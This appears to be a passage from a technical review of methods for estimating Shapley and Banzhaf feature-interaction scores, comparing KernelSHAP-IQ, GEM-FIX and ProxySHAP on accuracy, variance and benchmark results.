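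### Regression without choosing interactions

*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) estimates interactions one order at a time. It first estimates the Shapley values with KernelSHAP and subtracts the fitted function from the outputs, then fits the pair interactions to what is left, using different weights. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues proved that this second regression returns the exact Shapley interactions of all pairs when the sample includes every coalition. They conjecture a similar result for higher orders, which they checked numerically.

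They also use the results to divide credit between features and pairs, by subtracting half of each pair's interaction from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair. In a model of California house prices, latitude and longitude both had positive Shapley values for a house in San Francisco. After the subtraction, latitude's own score fell almost to zero, and much of the credit went to the pair, which identifies the location.

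KernelSHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than direct sampling on house prices (8 features) and bike rentals (12 features). On 14-token film reviews, the best sampling method was about as accurate for pairs but less accurate for triples. Errors in the lower-order estimates carry over to the higher-order ones. With 100 players, the regression for pairs needs at least 4,950 evaluations to determine its coefficients.

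Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije, in *Unlocking the Game*, avoid this limit with a method called GEM-FIX. It gives each of the $2^d-1$ non-empty sets a Möbius coefficient and penalizes the sum of their squares. The best solution has one number $\alpha_S$ for each sampled coalition, and the Möbius coefficient of $T$ is the sum of $\alpha_S$ over the sampled coalitions that contain $T$. To find these numbers, we only need to know how many non-empty sets each two coalitions have in common, which is $2^{|S\cap S'|}-1$. With $n$ samples, the computation takes on the order of $n^2d+n^3$ steps, even though the number of coefficients is exponential. The Shapley values follow directly:

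$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{2^{|S|}-1}{|S|}\,\alpha_S.$$

In simulations with randomly generated value functions, GEM-FIX estimated Shapley values more accurately than KernelSHAP, especially from small samples. For large inputs, however, its penalty poorly matches what we know about trained models. It penalizes all coefficients equally, which amounts to assuming that interactions of order 50 are as large as those of order two. Under this assumption, the outputs of two 50-player coalitions that share 25 players have a correlation of about $3\times10^{-8}$, so knowing one output barely helps to predict the other.

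Mohammadi and colleagues also propose a version that sets most of the $\alpha_S$ to zero, to make the important interactions easier to list. But a single non-zero $\alpha_S$ for a coalition of 50 players contributes to $2^{50}-1$ interactions. The sparsity is in the sampled coalitions, so it shortens the list of interactions only if those coalitions are small.

### Computing interactions from the leaves of a tree

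Like ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs, but it computes the interaction indices from the leaves without first computing Fourier coefficients.

A coalition reaches a leaf if it contains certain required players and none of certain excluded players. The leaf contributes to the score of a set $S$ only if every member of $S$ is on its path. Suppose that, apart from the members of $S$, the path has $a$ required and $b$ excluded players. The contribution to the Shapley interaction is then the leaf's value divided by

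$$(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a},$$

with a minus sign if an odd number of the members of $S$ are excluded. The reciprocal of this number is the probability that a random $T$, with all sizes equally likely, contains the $a$ required players and none of the $b$ excluded ones. For the Banzhaf interaction, the divisor is $2^{a+b}$.

We can check the rule on the small tree for "never" and "fails". The leaf with value −3 requires "fails" and excludes "never", so it contributes $+3$ to the pair. The leaf with value 1 requires both words, so it contributes $+1$. The remaining leaf contributes nothing because it does not involve "never". The total is 4, which agrees with $(-2)^2F(\{\text{never},\text{fails}\})$, since that coefficient was 1.

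The calculation for one set takes a single pass over the leaves. In a tree with 500 leaves and a depth of 20, each leaf affects at most 190 pairs, so there are at most 95,000 contributions in total. The same tree could have more than 500 million Fourier coefficients. On nine datasets, Thies and colleagues found that the leaf method was typically between two and more than 10,000 times faster than Fourier extraction. Fourier extraction was sometimes slightly faster, but only for third-order interactions in trees of depth three.

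Their comparison also shows that enforcing sparsity can make the estimates less accurate. The version of ProxySPEX they tested keeps the fewest Fourier coefficients that hold 95% of the fitted trees' squared Fourier mass. Raising this threshold brought its estimates closer to those of ProxySHAP, which discards no coefficients. On one dataset with 85 features, a threshold of 99.9% still discarded more than 48% of the coefficients and barely improved the estimates. Small coefficients matter more for interaction estimates than for $R^2$, because computing a Banzhaf interaction of order $k$ multiplies the error in its Fourier coefficient by $2^k$.

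### When the correction adds more noise than it removes

Like RegressionMSR for single features, ProxySHAP can estimate what the trees have missed from their errors on sampled coalitions. If all coalition sizes are equally likely, the variance of this correction for a Shapley interaction of order $k\ge2$ is at most on the order of

$$\frac{B^2d^{\,k-1}}{m},$$

where $B$ is the surrogate's largest error. For a single player, $\log d$ takes the place of $d^{k-1}$. Thies and colleagues also prove that the worst case really does grow this fast.

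The variance is high because a few rare coalitions have very large weights. With 100 players, the coalition that lacks only the two members of a given pair comes up about once in 500,000 draws and has a weight of 5,050. The coalition that lacks only the three members of a given triple comes up about once in 16 million draws and has a weight of 166,650. If the surrogate is off by 1 on every coalition, the proof's exact sums imply that the standard error after 10,000 draws is at most 0.03 for a Shapley value, 0.15 for a pair and 0.76 for a triple.

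For Banzhaf interactions estimated from uniform masks, the noise in each score does not grow with the number of players, but the number of scores does. Let $E$ be the energy of the surrogate's error and $E_k$ the part of it at order $k$. Correcting all the interactions of order $k$ removes a total squared error of $4^kE_k$ and adds about

$$4^k\binom dk\frac Em.$$

Since $E_k$ cannot exceed $E$, the correction can reduce the total error only if $m$ is larger than about $\binom dk$. This threshold is 435 for pairs and 4,060 for triples with 30 players, and rises to 4,950 and 161,700 with 100 players.

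These calculations assume separate samples for fitting and correcting the surrogate. ProxySHAP uses the same sample for both, because splitting it made the estimates less accurate, but the measured pattern is similar. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved estimates of pairwise Shapley interactions for up to about 90 features when the budget was large enough. For triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 features, even with large budgets. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when $m$ is much larger than $d^{k-1}$.

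For triples in large games, then, we usually have to report the surrogate's own interactions. Unlike with Shapley values, there is no practical way to remove the surrogate's bias, so accuracy depends on whether the model has the structure that the surrogate assumes.

### Results on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, molecules and synthetic functions, with 12 to 1,776 players. They explained 30 predictions per dataset and measured accuracy by the squared error divided by the sum of the squared true interactions. ProxySHAP was usually more accurate than KernelSHAP-IQ, ProxySPEX and direct sampling, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate for pairwise interactions on some datasets with 33 to 36 features when the budget was large.

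For pairwise interactions, a version of ProxySHAP that replaces the trees with a regression on all the interactions of interest sometimes did better than the tree-based version, but it does not scale to large numbers of interactions.

The tree settings also affect accuracy. For the three datasets with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth three were much more accurate than the default of 100 trees of depth six. Trees of depth three have no interactions above order three, so this setting works best when higher-order interactions contribute little.

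As in the OddSHAP benchmark, the results for large inputs come mostly from models that give a tree surrogate an advantage. For tables with up to 25 features, Thies and colleagues explained a neural network, TabPFN, and evaluated every coalition. For larger tables, they explained boosted trees, whose exact interactions they could compute with the leaf formula. The largest neural network inputs with known interactions were molecules with 35 players. The synthetic functions had 70 and 90 players but were sums of 30 and 10 AND functions, respectively, so they were sparse by construction.

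Thies and colleagues also explained CLIP on 200 image–caption pairs, with about 60 to 72 players and between 1,000 and 100,000 evaluations. They ranked features by their estimated interactions, then inserted or deleted them in that order and measured how the output changed. ProxySHAP gave better rankings than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. The correction took about ten times as long and brought no improvement. The results are encouraging for a deep model, but without exact interactions to compare against, they do not show how accurate the individual scores are.

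### Models with a long tail

A long tail of small coefficients harms estimates of interactions more than estimates of Shapley values. In the earlier example of 14 players, the 12,911 sets of order six and above share 5% of the variance equally. If orders one, two and three hold 80%, 12% and 3%, a surrogate that is exact up to order three and has no higher terms reaches an $R^2$ of 0.95. The table shows the typical size of its errors, in standard deviations of $f$, assuming that the coefficients within each order have equal magnitude and that those of order six and above have random signs.

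| Score | Typical size | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Shapley interaction of a pair | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Shapley interaction of a triple | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The Shapley values are off by about 6%, the pair interactions by more than a third, and the triple interactions by more than their own size. The relative error grows with order because higher-order scores are smaller and the factor $2^k$ magnifies the errors in their coefficients. If a few triples hold most of the third-order energy, they can still stand out from the errors, so sparsity can make the largest interactions reliable even when most of the small ones are not.

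A paragraph of several hundred words has too many coalitions to evaluate them all, so we cannot avoid the problem that way. On inputs of this length from DROP, SPEX left much of the variance in Llama's outputs unexplained. The score reported for a triple in such a text could therefore be mostly error, unless it is much larger than the rest.

We can check a few reported interactions separately. If we draw coalitions in proportion to the weights of one chosen set of order $k$, the variance of the correction is at most $4^kB^2/m$ for any number of players, where $B$ is the surrogate's largest error and $m$ is the number of new evaluations. For a triple and 10,000 evaluations, the standard error is at most 8% of $B$. Each triple needs its own sample, so this is practical for a short list of candidates but not for all 161,700 triples.
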